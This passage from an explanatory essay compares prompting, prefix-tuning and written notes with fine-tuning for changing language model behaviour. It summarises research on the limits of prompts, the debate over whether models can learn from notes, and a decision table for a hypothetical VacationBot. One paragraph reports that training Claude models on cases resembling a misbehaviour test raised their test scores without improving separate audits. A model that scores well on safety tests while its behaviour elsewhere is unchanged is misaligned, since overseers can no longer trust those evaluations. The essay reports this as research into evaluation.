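Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny transformers using prefix-tuning, which places learned numbers in front of the input at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, but most prefixes have no equivalent text. So if the best prefix can't get a model to do a task, no text prompt of the same length can either.

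One model learned to sort digits from smallest to largest and got 91% of the lists right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort from largest to smallest with 85% accuracy, but using a prefix instead of fine-tuning gave 0%. The model had learned to look for the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

Another model learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each. When nothing indicated which task to do, it had to guess, and got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix could make the model do any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger version of this model, a prefix could also combine two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy at counting how often each digit appeared, which none of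 the four tasks had taught. An adapter with the same number of trained values as the prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy in a similar model.

A prompt can select or combine skills the model already has, but it may not be able to add a new one. Petrov and colleagues point out that large models learn very complex behaviour from their training data, and that their experiments can't show how far the limits apply to such models. A prompt can also change attention in later layers, though less freely than training can. The proof covers text placed before the material the model is working on, whereas a critique comes after the answer it criticises. Whether text in that position can do more is an open question.

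*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of the explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, especially when the prefix was long, but the models still performed badly. The two results are compatible, since the strict limit applies only to the relative attention within a single layer. But if performance stays poor even when attention changes, fixed attention can't be the whole reason that prefixes fail.

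Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from probability instead. They treat a well-trained model as something that has seen many tasks and uses the context to infer which one it now faces. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task τ given prompt *s* is

*P*(τ | *s*) ∝ *P*(*s* | τ) × *P*(τ)

*P*(τ) is how common the task was in training, and *P*(*s* | τ) is how likely the prompt would be if τ were the task. A prompt works by making one task much more probable than the rest. If *P*(τ) is zero, no prompt can make that task probable.

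Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A small network learns to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Suppose someone wants the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of eight flips with one head gives the correct prediction, 2/10, and a much longer prompt with about 20% heads makes that prediction shift less as new flips come in. Genewein and colleagues allowed prompts of only six flips, where the closest possible prediction is 25%, and found that even the best of these fell short of ideal predictions for the 20% coin. A "soft prompt", made of learned numbers that don't correspond to any flips, did reach the ideal.

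The next experiment used two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with each equally likely to be chosen. The ideal predictor allows for both coins until the flips show which one was chosen. No prompt could make the network do this. After fifty heads and fifty tails, it would predict as if the coin were fair, which neither coin is, and after a prompt made mostly of tails, it would predict as if the first coin had been chosen. Soft prompts failed too, even when four times as long. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, and so did training an adapter on the transformer.

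In practice, a prompt can describe in one sentence how VacationBot should treat families and business travellers differently, even though the conditions given by Genewein and colleagues, taken literally, would rule this out. The model has read plenty of text in which people act differently in different situations. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a model trained on so much data, and their conditions are most useful as a rough guide. The right prompt may exist if the task probably appeared in the training data, but more rewording is unlikely to help with a task unlike anything there.

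Even when a good prompt exists, finding it can be hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can bring a model's error below a given level is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But this is a worst-case result, and the loops that rewrite prompts automatically often find good ones.

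Yu and colleagues also proved that a very short prompt will probably not fix a model's failure at a long task, and that an extremely long one can lead the model to give the same answer to every question of the same length. The second result describes an extreme case, since everyday products get sensible answers with prompts far longer than the replies. A third, more practical result is that the number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for the prompt's success on those examples to carry over to new cases. Someone who writes three pages of rules in response to two complaints therefore has little reason to expect all the rules to generalise.

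### Notes or new weights

The theory implies that prompting can do a lot, because current models have many skills to select and combine. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text could become a main way for models to learn. In 2025 posts quoted by Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, he compared a language model to a colleague with anterograde amnesia, because the model can't form new long-term memories and has only its context window to rely on. He called ChatGPT's memory feature a crude first attempt at a remedy and proposed a new kind of learning, tentatively named "system prompt learning".

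Karpathy says the first stage of training gives a model knowledge and fine-tuning gives it habits. But people often learn by solving a problem and remembering, in words, what to try next time, which is more like editing a system prompt. A written review of a failure also contains much more information than a reward, which is a single number. GEPA's results in comparison with reinforcement learning and ACE's growing list of lessons both support this view.

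Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks notes will never be enough. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. The models were decent at first but didn't improve. He could keep adjusting the prompt, but that led to nothing like the progress his human editors made by noticing small things for themselves and working out what his audience liked.

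Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play from reading them. He acknowledges that models learn within a session. When he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay and told the model he had done so, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. But by the end of the session, the model had lost that understanding. In his experience, summaries don't solve this, because Claude Code would undo an improvement after condensing a conversation if the summary left out the reason for it.

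He still held this view in August 2026, when he wrote in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI systems won't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next. Two months earlier, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he had set out the best case against it. Employers often find that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a context window could hold six months of work, and the model could learn from all of it, there might be no need to update the weights.

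Others are divided too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough, because newer models are better at ignoring notes that don't apply and finding details in a long context.

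The saxophone comparison is weakest where it treats every student as a beginner, because a language model has already practised a vast number of written tasks. Notes can help the model use skills it already has, as a prefix did in the sorting experiments. The comparison fits best for skills that nobody can put into words. TellOnce's results show the difference, since its saved rules greatly reduced violations of users' stated preferences but barely improved an agent's first attempts at new programs.

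In Patel's essay example, the model improved after seeing his rewritten paragraphs, so it might help to save those paragraphs instead of a summary of what he liked about them. Examples also did better than instructions in the emotion experiments. Saved paragraphs wouldn't reproduce an editor's years of experience, but they could keep some of what is now lost when each session ends.

A third possibility is for models to update their own weights as they work. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and then trains on them. With this method, a small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving more than 70%. According to the column, AI companies have not yet released models that keep learning in this way, and safety tests done before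 release would no longer describe a model whose weights keep changing. Users would also have no simple way to find a mistaken correction among billions of weights, whereas they can read and delete a mistaken note.

### Training can miss its target too

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a correction will apply in the right places. The effect of the Nerdy reward spread too widely, and other training has had too narrow an effect. Kutasov and colleagues found in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models on cases resembling a particular test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, although it looked less like the test. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training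 "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Genewein and colleagues give a related reason to prefer prompts in some cases. Models sometimes generalise better from information in their context than from the same information in their weights. If a developer trains a model on 500 conversations in which VacationBot asks about interests, the bot might ask only in similar conversations, or it might start asking when someone wants a refund. A trained model therefore needs the same tests as a new prompt, including fresh requests and requests outside the rule's scope.

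An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer has to train another adapter whenever that model is withdrawn. With a prompt, the developer can try the same text on a new model that day, though it may not work as well there.

### Deciding what to do next

Before turning to training, a developer should find out why the prompt is failing. Suppose VacationBot still plans trips without asking about interests in 4 of 20 test conversations. The developer should first test the rule about asking by itself, with the rest of the prompt removed. If the failures disappear, the other rules are interfering with it, and tidying the prompt would take less work than training.

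If the failures continue, the developer can add two or three sample conversations in which the bot asks the question well. If the model then succeeds, it has the skill, and the examples can stay in the prompt. If it succeeds only sometimes on the same request, it has the skill but uses it unreliably, and a check in code may catch the failures. If it fails every time, even with good examples and all the relevant facts, it may lack the skill. Trying the same prompt on a stronger model takes minutes and should come before any training.

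An unwanted habit needs a different test, because the model can write without it. The developer can remove the instruction and see whether the habit returns, as the goblins do in Codex. If the instruction works and has few drawbacks, leaving it in place is reasonable. Training becomes worthwhile when the habit appears across many products, when it keeps appearing despite the instruction, or when the behaviour has to hold even if users try to talk the model out of it.

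Training also needs many examples. A single complaint is enough to write a rule, but not to train a model on what the rule should cover. Maiya and colleagues used thousands of examples for each personality, which they could generate because a larger model already behaved correctly when prompted. If a prompt produces the right behaviour on any model, that model's outputs can serve as training data. If none does, people will have to write the examples, and someone needs a reliable way to score the results.

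Someone in a chat window can still report the fault to the company, which can look for a cause in its own training.

| What the tests show | What to try next | Is training needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact, such as the traveller's arrival airport | Put the fact in the context | No |
| The rule works alone but fails in the full prompt | Remove, merge or reword the other rules | No |
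| The rule fails as a description but works with examples | Keep the examples in the prompt | No |
| The model usually follows the rule, and a program can recognise a lapse | Add a check in code | No |
| The rule fails on this model but works on another | Change models, or use the better model's outputs as training data | Only if changing models is impractical |
| An instruction suppresses a habit, which returns without it | Keep the instruction for now, and look for the cause in the training data or rewards | Yes, if the habit is widespread or keeps breaking through |
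| The behaviour disappears when users push against it | Train the behaviour in, and keep a check for serious lapses | Yes, if it has to hold against users' wishes |
| A model update makes behaviour worse across many tasks | Go back to the earlier version if it is still available, with a prompt as a temporary fix | Yes, before the developer releases the update again |
| Several models fail even with the facts, good examples and time to reason | Collect examples and a reliable score, or give the task to a person | Yes, if the task is common enough to justify the cost |
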